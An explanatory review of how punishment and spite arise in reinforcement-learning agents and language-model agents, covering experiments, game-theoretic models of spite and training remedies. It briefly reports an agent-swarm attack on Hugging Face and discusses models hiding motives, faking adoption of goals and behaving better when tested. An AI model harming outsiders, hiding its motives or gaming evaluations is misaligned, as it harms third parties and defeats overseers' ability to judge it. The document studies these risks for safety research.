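*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Köster and colleagues on how agents learn to enforce rules. Twelve agents collected berries and could punish one another. They sometimes punished agents that had done nothing wrong, but did so less often when the environment also contained "silly rules" that benefited nobody, probably because the extra rules gave them more practice at telling violations from permitted acts. Berries were plentiful and no agent had to give anything up for the group, so the innocent targets were rule-followers rather than cooperators in the sense of the public goods game.

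Dasgupta and Musolesi's own experiment does involve cooperators. Five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, ten rounds at a time, for 2,000 episodes. After each round an agent could punish its own partner, a member of another pair, or either, depending on the version. Punishing took 10 units from the punisher and only 3 from the target. An agent that punished a defector also received 7 units in some runs and 12 in others.

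| | Punisher's net reward | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | 3 |
| Punishing a defector, with a payment of 7 | −3 | 3 |
| Punishing a defector, with a payment of 12 | +2 | 3 |

When the payment was 7, the agents never learned to punish and cooperation failed in every version, even when punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation and the agents could choose partners by reputation. This seems to conflict with Hilbe and Traulsen's model, in which reputation made punishing defectors worthwhile. But agents that could punish only their own partners saw just the last moves when deciding whether to cooperate, so a punisher's reputation couldn't deter them from defecting. In the other versions they did see reputations, but each was a single number that reflected both cooperation and punishment, so an agent could earn a good one without punishing anybody.

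When the payment was 12, all versions reached high levels of cooperation. Punishing a defector was profitable at that level, so it was not costly punishment in the sense used here.

The agents did punish cooperators. Where they could punish only their own partners, this was common at first. The agents began by making nearly nine in ten decisions at random, so many of these early punishments were probably exploration. From about episode 140 they learned that punishing defectors benefited them, and soon they punished almost nobody else. Cooperation rose sharply from around episode 350.

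Agents that punished members of other pairs never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly that these agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least, because their agents had twice as many chances to waste reward on punishing cooperators.

These penalties look like mistakes that the agents had not yet unlearned, since neither profit nor rivalry can explain them. In a population of five, as calculated earlier, the target must lose more than four times as much as the punisher before the punisher gains on its average rival. Here the target lost less than a third as much. We can't tell from these penalties whether the agents would learn to punish cooperators if doing so benefited them.

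### Deciding in advance what counts as defection

Tang and colleagues gave each agent a separate network for recognising defection. The network learns to predict which action by another agent would reduce its owner's reward the most. If the other agent has n possible actions, any action with a predicted probability above 1/n counts as a defection. The worst action receives the full penalty, and less harmful defections receive a smaller one.

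The agent also tracks whether its penalties work. If they failed to reduce another agent's defections in four of the last ten periods, it punishes that agent's next defection with only 60% probability.

The rule decides when agents punish and reduces their payoffs for doing so, so an agent can't become a second-order free rider. In a public goods game with five players and tripled contributions, contributing 1 unit returns 0.6, for a loss of 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a defector δ, contributing becomes worthwhile when 4δ is above 0.4, or δ is above 0.1. In simulations, the agents needed higher fines, 0.2 when punishers lost little by punishing and 0.3 when they lost more.

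Agents could punish a cooperator only if the network had labeled cooperation as harmful, which it did not do in the public goods game. Full contributors received no penalty, while agents that gave 0.2 or 0.1 units received 70% and 79% of the full penalty, respectively. The agents also did not punish an opponent programmed to always cooperate.

Results depended heavily on which actions the penalties targeted. Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, which penalized arbitrary actions. In a game where two agents collect coins, their combined reward dropped from 24.6 to 0.01.

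This method defines defection as whatever hurts the judging agent. That works well in a public goods game because free riding hurts everyone else. In a contest for a scarce resource, however, a rival's honest success also lowers an agent's reward, and the same network would presumably mark that success for punishment.

Tang and colleagues also tested an older method that gives agents extra reward for punishing whatever the group disapproves of. In the coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins, because punishing had become their best source of reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi also rewarded punishment, but only when the target had defected.

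### A language model in the 16-city game

Language models are trained on many descriptions of people punishing one another, so they might start punishing in the first round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this with the game that Herrmann and colleagues used in 16 cities. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The study is a single-author working draft, and Qwen 2.5 is an old model family by 2026 standards.

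The right-hand columns of the table show how many more punishment points a player received for each extra token it had contributed. A positive number means high contributors received more punishment.

| Parameters (billions) | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra points per token, all rounds | Extra points per token, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
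| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Three of the smaller models punished high contributors more than low contributors, two hardly distinguished between them, and the largest punished low contributors more. Model size had no steady effect. Punishment slightly lowered contributions at every size, whereas in the human studies that Teo cites, it raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens.

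Teo concludes that the models punish high contributors by reflex, because the pattern appears in the first round. But only the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters showed it then, while the one with 7 billion did the opposite and changed later. Teo treats the pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication, since it also shifted considerably when the prompt called the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction". The program that read the models' answers counted any answer it couldn't interpret as zero punishment.

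The small models may not have understood what they were doing. The punishment prompt that Teo reproduces lists what each player put in the pot and requests a number of points for each, but it doesn't repeat what the pot is for. A weak model might give the most points to the players with the largest numbers, and so punish those who contributed most. An easy check would be to list what each player kept instead of what each gave, because a model that matches numbers would then punish the free riders.

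Teo also found no sign of revenge. The correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero at every size. But the prompt doesn't mention earlier penalties, so the models seem to have had no information that they had been punished. To test for revenge, the experimenter would have to tell each model that another player had punished it, and preferably which one.

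### When language models punish, and how much

Other studies have mostly looked at the punishment of selfish behaviour. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The divisions ranged from 15–15 to 20–10.

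People punished more as the division became less equal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models mostly accepted equal divisions but punished almost any unequal one, so a divider who kept 16 points was likely to lose all 16. The price also affected the models less than it affected people, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5, punished more when punishing was more expensive. Most of the models rarely punished fair dividers, although they could have, so they were very strict but not indiscriminate.

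All four models punished more when they first had to rate their emotions. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' decisions, and argue that patterns in the training text can't explain the increase. Their conclusion seems too strong. In human writing, a person who has just described their anger at an injustice often acts on it, and a model that continues text in the usual way would do the same.

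Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tested whether being observed affects punishment. Agents based on GPT-4o saw a player keep all of a $10 endowment, and could pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. 64.8% of agents punished when they knew a future partner would hear about their decision, compared with 48.9% when they knew it would stay private. The only possible target was selfish, so the experiment could not test for antisocial punishment.

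Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-percentage-point difference to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic motive. But each agent had received a made-up personality and had to describe its approach to fairness before deciding. Without these personalities, every agent punished. The rate of private punishment may therefore depend mainly on which personalities the researchers wrote.

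In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues described earlier, people could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *Corrupted by Reasoning* for seven agents at a time, all running on the same model, over 15 rounds. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. Agents could target any other member, including the highest contributor. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

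| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Punishment tokens per reward token |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
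| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Several of the reasoning models often tried to free-ride, but o3-mini at medium effort never contributed so little. Every model relied on rewards more than people did.

Agents can punish a fair amount even when their ratio of punishment to reward is low. If nobody punished, each agent would earn on average 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed, because rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. Llama's agents would have earned 51.2 tokens a round without punishment, but they earned 46.8. Each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total, so the shortfall of 4.4 implies about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for o3-mini at medium effort and almost none for GPT-4o. Llama's agents therefore seem to have punished nearly as much as o3-mini's, while rewarding far more. These averages don't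 show whom the agents punished, so the punishment could have been prosocial, antisocial or both.

### How newer models respond to exploitation

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended. Both copies could then apologise before each chose whether to cooperate. The models could not pay to punish each other, so they could retaliate only by defecting.

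When one copy exploited the other and then apologised, the exploited copy cooperated in the next round 76% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for GPT-5.5, 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21% for Mistral Large 3. When the exploiter did not apologise, the exploited copy of Claude then cooperated 46% of the time. The copies chose whether to apologise, so the apology may not have caused the difference.

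Defecting after being exploited could be revenge, but it was also the better move for a selfish player. In one version of the game, defecting reduced a player's penalty from 2 to 0 if the other cooperated, and from 10 to 6 if the other defected. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always went back to cooperating when both copies had defected, so they weren't just playing selfishly. They may have been retaliating before cooperating again, which is a sensible strategy in a repeated game. Adding an option to hurt the other player at a loss to oneself would help to separate these motives.

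### Why this behaviour doesn't yet show spite

When agents trained by trial and error punish, their reward is usually a simpler explanation than a spiteful preference. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents punished defectors when they gained 2 units by doing so, but didn't learn to punish when they lost 3. If harming others had been rewarding in itself, some agents should have punished despite the loss.

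Language models are harder to interpret, because at least three other explanations predict the same behaviour.

People in stories, news reports and published experiments punish those who cheat. A model that has learned to continue such texts will often imitate them and punish where a person would, whether or not it has any motive to harm. It could copy revenge and cruelty in the same way.

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In the study by Cross and colleagues, adding made-up personalities lowered the punishment rate from 100% to about half or two-thirds. In a separate public goods game, they added a question about how to maximise long-term earnings. Contributions in the basic version then declined over the rounds, which had not happened without the question. A prompt that describes a penalty and asks how many points to assign may also suggest that the experimenter expects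 some punishment.

A model may punish strategically, to deter free riding or to look trustworthy. The difference between public and private punishment fits this explanation if the model worked out the benefit for itself rather than copying how people behave when others are watching.

### A test that could separate the explanations

If a model regularly pays to punish a free rider in the four-player game, an experimenter could make four changes, one at a time, to see whether the punishment continues.

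| Change | Strategy | Instructions | Imitation | Spiteful preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game is over and nobody will learn of the penalty | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| The prompt drops any personality or talk of fairness and asks the model to keep as many tokens as it can | Continues if it pays | Stops | Continues | Continues if strong enough |
| The same payoffs appear in an unfamiliar setting with invented terms | Continues | Continues | Weakens | Continues |
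| The target secretly gets all its tokens back, and the model knows this before it pays | Continues if the target can be fooled | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Only a model with a spiteful preference would be expected to keep paying to punish through the first three changes and stop at the fourth. The first change resembles the secret punishment that Crockett and colleagues used with people. The fourth is the most informative because it keeps the act of punishing and removes only the harm, which gives a model acting out the role of an indignant player no reason to stop.

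The experimenter should also vary the target. If a model gives up some of its own payoff to harm free riders but leaves cooperators alone, its preference would be vengeful. If it harms cooperators just as readily, it would have a broader preference for harming others. The experimenter could test for rivalry by making punishment reduce both players' payoffs equally, as Falk and colleagues did.

Before choosing, the model should have to work out what each player will end up with, since a model that gets this wrong may do harm by accident. It should also be able to raise another player's earnings for the same price as lowering them. Otherwise, a model that tends to use whatever option it is offered would look spiteful.

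The results could still be hard to interpret. A capable model might recognise the public goods game behind the invented terms, or realise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. At some point, imitation and spite may also stop being competing explanations. The definition of spite used here depends on the motive, not its origin. A model that copied its hostility from human writing therefore has a spiteful preference if it gives up some of its own payoff to harm others in settings unlike anything it has read, and stops when harm is impossible.

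Agents trained by trial and error need a different version of the test. Dasgupta and Musolesi trained separate populations with the higher and lower rewards for punishing, so they did not find out what happens when agents learn to punish for a reward and then lose it. An experimenter could remove the reward after training and let the agents keep learning. They would probably keep punishing for a while out of habit, so the experimenter would need to compare how long they do so with how long they keep up a harmless action after its reward is also removed. If they gave up the harmless action quickly but kept punishing at a loss, habit alone would be a poor explanation.

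## Which training conditions would select for spite in AI, and can they be changed?

Developers decide what an AI system learns from, which other agents it meets in training and how to score it. In a 2023 essay, Macé and colleagues argue that some of these choices could produce a spiteful preference in four ways. Spite could win concessions from other agents. It could directly raise an agent's score if agents succeed by beating one another. A model could learn it from human behaviour. Or a tendency that did no harm in training could cause harm elsewhere, which researchers call a failure of generalisation.

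Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so a spiteful preference could outlast other habits formed in training. They reason about what training might do and report no experiments.

### Spite that wins concessions

An agent can benefit if others know that it will accept losses in order to hurt them. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, analyse this with a game in which two players each choose a number, a, and player i receives

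uᵢ = aᵢ(κaⱼ + m − aᵢ)

Here κ sets how much one player's choice helps or harms the other. If κ is −1 and m is 12, the players are like two firms that sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their combined output, and each earns the price times its own output. When one firm produces more, the price falls and the other firm earns less.

Each player tries to maximise not its own income but

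Vᵢ = uᵢ + αᵢuⱼ

A player with a positive α is altruistic, and one with a negative α is spiteful. Selection then favours the values of α that bring in the most income. Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that if players know each other's preferences, only one value is stable against rare newcomers with a different one:

α = κ/(2 − κ)

For the two firms this is −1/3, so selection favours spite.

| | Output of firm A | Output of firm B | Income of firm A | Income of firm B |
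|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both self-interested | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A spiteful, B self-interested | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 12.96 |
| Both spiteful | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The spiteful firm produces more because it welcomes Firm B's losses. Firm B expects this and cuts its output, so the spiteful firm earns more than before. Spite therefore spreads, although both firms end up poorer once both are spiteful. Neither can then gain by giving up spite, because a self-interested firm earns only 12.96 against a spiteful one.

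Spite brings this advantage only if others know about it. If firm B thinks A is self-interested, B produces 4. A spiteful A then produces about 4.67 and earns 15.56, less than the 16 it would earn without spite.

The same formula gives a positive α when κ is positive. If each player's choice helps the other and κ is 0.5, the stable value of α is 1/3, so selection favours altruism. When agents know each other's preferences, selection can therefore favour either altruism or spite, depending on whether their actions help or harm one another.

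DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that an agent could also win concessions without wanting to do harm. A firm committed to producing 4.8 whatever happened would earn the same 17.28. In a single game, a fixed action is also simpler than working out the best response to each opponent, and if complexity is penalized, simple strategies displace spiteful preferences. But an agent that plays many different games would need a separate fixed action for each. In their simulations, a general preference about others' payoffs became stable again when the penalty for these separate rules was large enough. If neural networks face a similar trade-off, training on a wide range of competitive games would be more likely to produce general spite than training on one.

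### Selection by rank

Suppose two agents each score 10, and one gives up 1 point to lower the other's score by 3. It now leads 9 to 7.

| | Harmful agent's score | Other agent's score | Who survives if the developer keeps the higher scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 10 | 10 | Either |
| One agent pays 1 to take 3 | 9 | 7 | The harmful agent |

A developer who selects the higher-scoring agent gets one that performs worse than it did before. If the developer had instead compared the agent's score of 9 with the 10 it earned when it left the other agent alone, the developer would have favored leaving the other alone.

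The incentive to harm a rival is usually weaker in larger groups. If five agents score 10 each, one that pays 1 to take 3 from a single rival drops from joint first to fourth. But an agent may still gain if one particular rival is keeping it from a higher rank. If it scores 10, the leader scores 11 and everyone else scores 5, it can make the same attack on the leader and win by 9 to 8.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues think evolution plausibly selected for vengefulness, aggression and spitefulness towards outsiders in humans (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). They warn that competitive training could select for similar traits in AI, for example when developers choose agents by relative performance or train them to fight over a limited resource.

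Tournaments have the same problem. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players occasionally get the chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, secretly and without losing any themselves. A player who only wants points has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank should always do it, and should even be willing to give up a few points for the chance.

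Oesterheld's solution is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against strategies from the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own group. Harming an opponent then can't improve a strategy's rank. However, each strategy meets fewer opponents (20 instead of 39 with 40 entrants), so its score measures its quality less reliably. Oesterheld also warns that the incentive to harm opponents returns if outsiders compare scores across the groups and people care about the result.

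AI developers could use the same design by having agents from two pools play each other and keeping the best from each pool. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive to hurt opponents was fairly insignificant in past Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, because those games offered few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. More complex training environments may offer many such ways.

Relative scoring can also enter through the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for language models, generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. This normally gives a model no reason to do harm, because one answer can't lower another's score. But the method could reward harm if a developer applied it to agents playing in the same game. In the example above, the average after the attack is 8, so the method would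 reinforce the attack, whereas it would reinforce neither agent's behavior if both scored 10.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Stronger Together* that the method's usual way of grouping answers fails for teams of agents because prompts differ by role and turn. Comparing an agent with other runs of the same role, rather than with its partners, would avoid rewarding it for harming them.

### Learning spite from people

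A model can also learn to retaliate without competing against anyone. If it imitates people who often take revenge, even when they gain nothing, a preference for revenge would help it predict what they do. It could also acquire this preference from human feedback, if the people who rate its answers approve of harsh retaliation.

Hammond and colleagues mention other human tendencies that could make conflict worse. Negotiators often assume that one side can gain only what the other loses, even when both could gain. They also tend to judge fairness in ways that favour themselves. A model that copied both tendencies might treat an ordinary disagreement as a contest, and the other side's demands as a wrong that deserves punishment. It could then behave spitefully without having a general wish to harm others.

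A model could learn vengefulness from human writing even if its own training never selected for it. The experiments with language models in the previous section could not show whether this has happened.

### Threats that training never tests

People sometimes take revenge far out of proportion to the offence. Macé and colleagues suggest that this may be because a desire that evolved to deter others generalised badly, and that something similar could happen in AI.

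In one example, agents learn to cooperate under the threat of a "grim trigger", a rule of never cooperating again with anyone who defects once. If the threat works perfectly, nobody defects, so no agent has to carry it out. Training then can't make an overly harsh threat milder, because the harshness never affects any agent's score.

The same thing could happen in the four-player public goods game, where a threat of five deduction points deters a selfish player as well as a threat of ten. If everyone contributes, the players earn the same whichever threat they have learned. Their earnings differ only if someone free-rides by mistake after training, in which case five points destroy 20 tokens in total and ten destroy 40.

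Agents that learn by trial and error sometimes defect at random, especially early on, so training would probably correct some excessive threats. But these random defections become rarer as the agents explore less, and a threat that forms late in training may never be tested. Macé and colleagues add that a simple desire to hurt defectors may be easier for a model to learn than a way of calculating the right penalty. Training could therefore produce vengefulness even though its designers rewarded only cooperation.

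### How frontier models train with other agents

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models together with other agents, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews that the agents have tools for messaging one another and are encouraged to work toward goals together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

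The article connects this training with an attack in July 2026 by hundreds of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents organised themselves into teams, and some made sacrifices for the group's aim. The attack shows that cooperation among AI agents need not extend to anyone outside the group. It isn't evidence of spite, since agents can harm outsiders merely to reach a goal.

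Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys what is publicly known about training models to work in teams. The clearest industrial example is Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained to coordinate up to 100 subordinate agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also describe coding products in which several agents work in parallel, but the public material Zhang reviewed doesn't disclose whether those agents are trained to coordinate. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, ten use rewards shared by the team, four use purely individual rewards and 15 use a mixture. Many of the others don't use training rewards at all, and Zhang cautions that the collection doesn't represent the whole field.

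Much other training rewards a model for succeeding at a task, regardless of how other agents perform. Schmid's *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* reports that all three companies reward verifiable results. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes a similar approach at OpenAI, which rewarded reasoning that led to successful output but revealed little else about its methods. Such rewards give a model no direct reason to lower another agent's score.

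Some researchers train language models through competition. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models play two-player zero-sum games against copies of themselves, so one player's gain is the other's loss. *GameSmith* (2026) aims to scale up this kind of training with synthesised games. But public information is too limited to tell how much zero-sum play is used to train the leading commercial models.

### How far the comparison with evolution holds

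Hammond and colleagues distinguish two processes that can shape an AI system. The first is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its training score. They compare this to the development of a single organism. The second is selection by developers, users and regulators, who choose which models to use, copy or ban. They consider this more like natural selection.

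Animals compete for a limited number of places, so a rival's loss can help them, but an agent that learns through gradient updates doesn't have to compete this way. If its reward is its own score, giving up 1 point to make another agent lose 3 lowers its reward by 1, so training discourages it. Spite can directly raise the reward only when the reward depends on doing better than others or on taking something from them.

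Gradient updates also make it harder to learn spite as a commitment. A vengeful animal may benefit from its reputation for the rest of its life, and all of that benefit counts toward its fitness. In reinforcement learning, an update usually credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same episode. If revenge makes other agents more careful only in later episodes, the update treats it as a loss. Learning spite as a commitment therefore requires long episodes in which agents remember one another, some other way for agents to learn each other's preferences, or developers who select whole agents by their success over many encounters.

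Selection can favour animals that spare their kin, but a model has no reason to spare a copy of itself unless the training reward provides one. In zero-sum self-play, a model learns to beat an opponent identical to itself, whereas two copies with a shared reward would learn to help each other.

Developers also choose the reward, whereas no one chose reproductive success as the standard for natural selection. Of the four routes to spite, the direct one, in which harming others raises an agent's own reward, is the easiest to remove, because a developer can stop ranking agents. But developers don't control which of their finished models succeed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that competition between developers will determine which characteristics become common, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this process to favour selfish agents.

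Even if Hendrycks is right about selfishness, his argument doesn't extend easily to spite. A selfish agent has no reason to accept a loss just to harm someone else. Customers choose models largely for their usefulness, which doesn't normally depend on damaging other models. Competition would favour spite if a model could sabotage its rivals at little loss to itself, and more so if it had few rivals. It could also favour models known for retaliating, if that reputation won better deals for their users.

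A language model learns dispositions by imitating human writing before any developer rewards or selects it, so changing the later rewards would not remove this source of spite. Such imitation has no close counterpart in genetic inheritance, although people do learn from one another. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes that combined such dispositions with selection. Agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations based on Claude kept cooperating in about 80% to 90% of cases, while those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined. Gemini populations were often below 60%. The models are old, but the result suggests that the same selection can have different effects depending on what a model has already learned.

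Failures of generalisation can occur despite all these differences, because any learner can carry a habit into a situation where it does harm. Unlike evolution, AI developers can deliberately create the situations missing from training and continue training.

### Changing the training

The simplest remedy is to select agents by their own scores rather than by rank. This is easy where developers can measure performance directly, but it doesn't remove conflict over a limited resource. If two agents must divide 20 units, each still raises its own score by leaving the other with less. Macé and colleagues therefore also suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others.

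How large this reward must be depends on the game. Suppose an agent's reward is its lead over its opponent, plus w times the opponent's score. Giving up 1 point to make the opponent lose 3 increases the lead by 2 but reduces the second term by 3w. Harm stops being worthwhile when w is more than 2/3, so a small bonus for the opponent's score would not be enough in this case.

A developer could also replace zero-sum games with other tasks, but this might sacrifice useful abilities. *SPIRAL* reports that zero-sum self-play improved reasoning in ways that carried over broadly, while training against a fixed opponent failed. OpenAI's earlier *Competitive self-play* describes simulated robots that learned to tackle and feint when rewarded only for winning or losing. A robot trained at sumo wrestling could later stay upright in simulated wind without having trained in it.

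Such results show that skills learned in a contest can transfer to a setting without an opponent, but not whether a wish to see others lose would transfer too. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on zero-sum games and another on cooperative games of similar difficulty, then letting both give up points to reduce a stranger's score when they had nothing to gain from it. If the two copies behaved alike, removing zero-sum games from training would be hard to justify. Macé and colleagues would in any case keep the games needed for safety methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other.

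Filtering the training data addresses imitation, but is hard to do thoroughly. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as explicit material, in GPT-5.6's training data. Removing revenge would be a much larger task because it appears throughout history, fiction and ordinary arguments. A model trained without any examples of it would also be bad at predicting people. Filtering the smaller sets of examples that developers want a model to imitate is more practical. Developers can also tell the writers of those examples not to demonstrate pointless retaliation.

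Developers could also search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it. This could correct threats that ordinary training never tests, particularly if developers make some agents defect on purpose. But they would need to distinguish spite from useful punishment, which is often impossible from a single act. Penalising all punishment might leave the agent unable to deter cheating, while a capable agent might learn to hide its motive if only spiteful-looking punishment were penalised.

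Even a successful change to training may not change an AI system's lasting goals. Macé and colleagues think their remedies would matter most where developers have failed to give a system the intended goals. If motives formed early in training persist, developers would have to predict which motives an environment produces and how these combine into a final goal. If early training has little lasting effect, a less competitive reward could still help, but only if the system adopts something like that reward as its goal instead of pretending to. Macé and colleagues are not confident that either condition holds.

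In 2025 there was little direct evidence about which training conditions would select for spite in AI. Hammond and colleagues listed as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own performance, and whether any difference would survive further training. They cited one related experiment, by Fu and colleagues, in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive bargainers.

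### Would a less spiteful AI be easier to exploit?

If others know that an AI system won't accept losses to hurt them, they may offer it worse terms. In the two-firm example, a spiteful firm that becomes self-interested loses income whatever the other firm is like, as long as that firm knows about the change.

| The other firm is | Changing firm's income, before → after | Combined income, before → after |
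|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 17.28 → 16 | 30.24 → 32 |
| Spiteful | 13.5 → 12.96 | 27 → 30.24 |

The two firms together earn more in both cases, but the people whose AI system gave up its advantage lose out. Macé and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect it to be fairly small, for three reasons. Other agents may not know what shaped the system's preferences, so they may not notice that it has become less spiteful. They may also have committed to a bargaining position that doesn't depend on such information. Finally, if the remedies matter mainly where developers have failed to give an AI system the right goals, the system that becomes easier to exploit will often not serve human interests.

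Their point about what others know is strong, because spite wins concessions only when others recognise it. If they can't, removing it doesn't weaken the bargaining position, and in the two-firm game removing it raises the firm's income. The objection therefore matters most where spite would have spread as a commitment. It matters less where spite came from imitation or a failure of generalisation, since such spite may never have won any concessions.

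The argument that the weakened system will often not serve human interests is less reassuring, because developers would apply the same remedies to systems that faithfully represent their users, and those users could lose out in negotiations. Macé and colleagues still think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

An AI system can deter others without being spiteful. Hammond and colleagues call vengefulness a crude way to sustain cooperation, and prefer penalties calibrated to avoid unnecessary losses. But a purely calculating agent has trouble making its threats credible, because it would not punish anyone in the final round, whereas a spiteful agent would want to.

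A possible answer is to train an AI system to follow whatever punishment policy it would have been best to commit to in advance, even when punishing no longer benefits it. Macé and colleagues consider this desirable in principle but perhaps difficult in practice. A simpler version would be a public rule with a fixed penalty, such as five deduction points for free riding. The rule could deter cheating even if the system had no desire to harm cheaters, as long as others believed the system would apply it.
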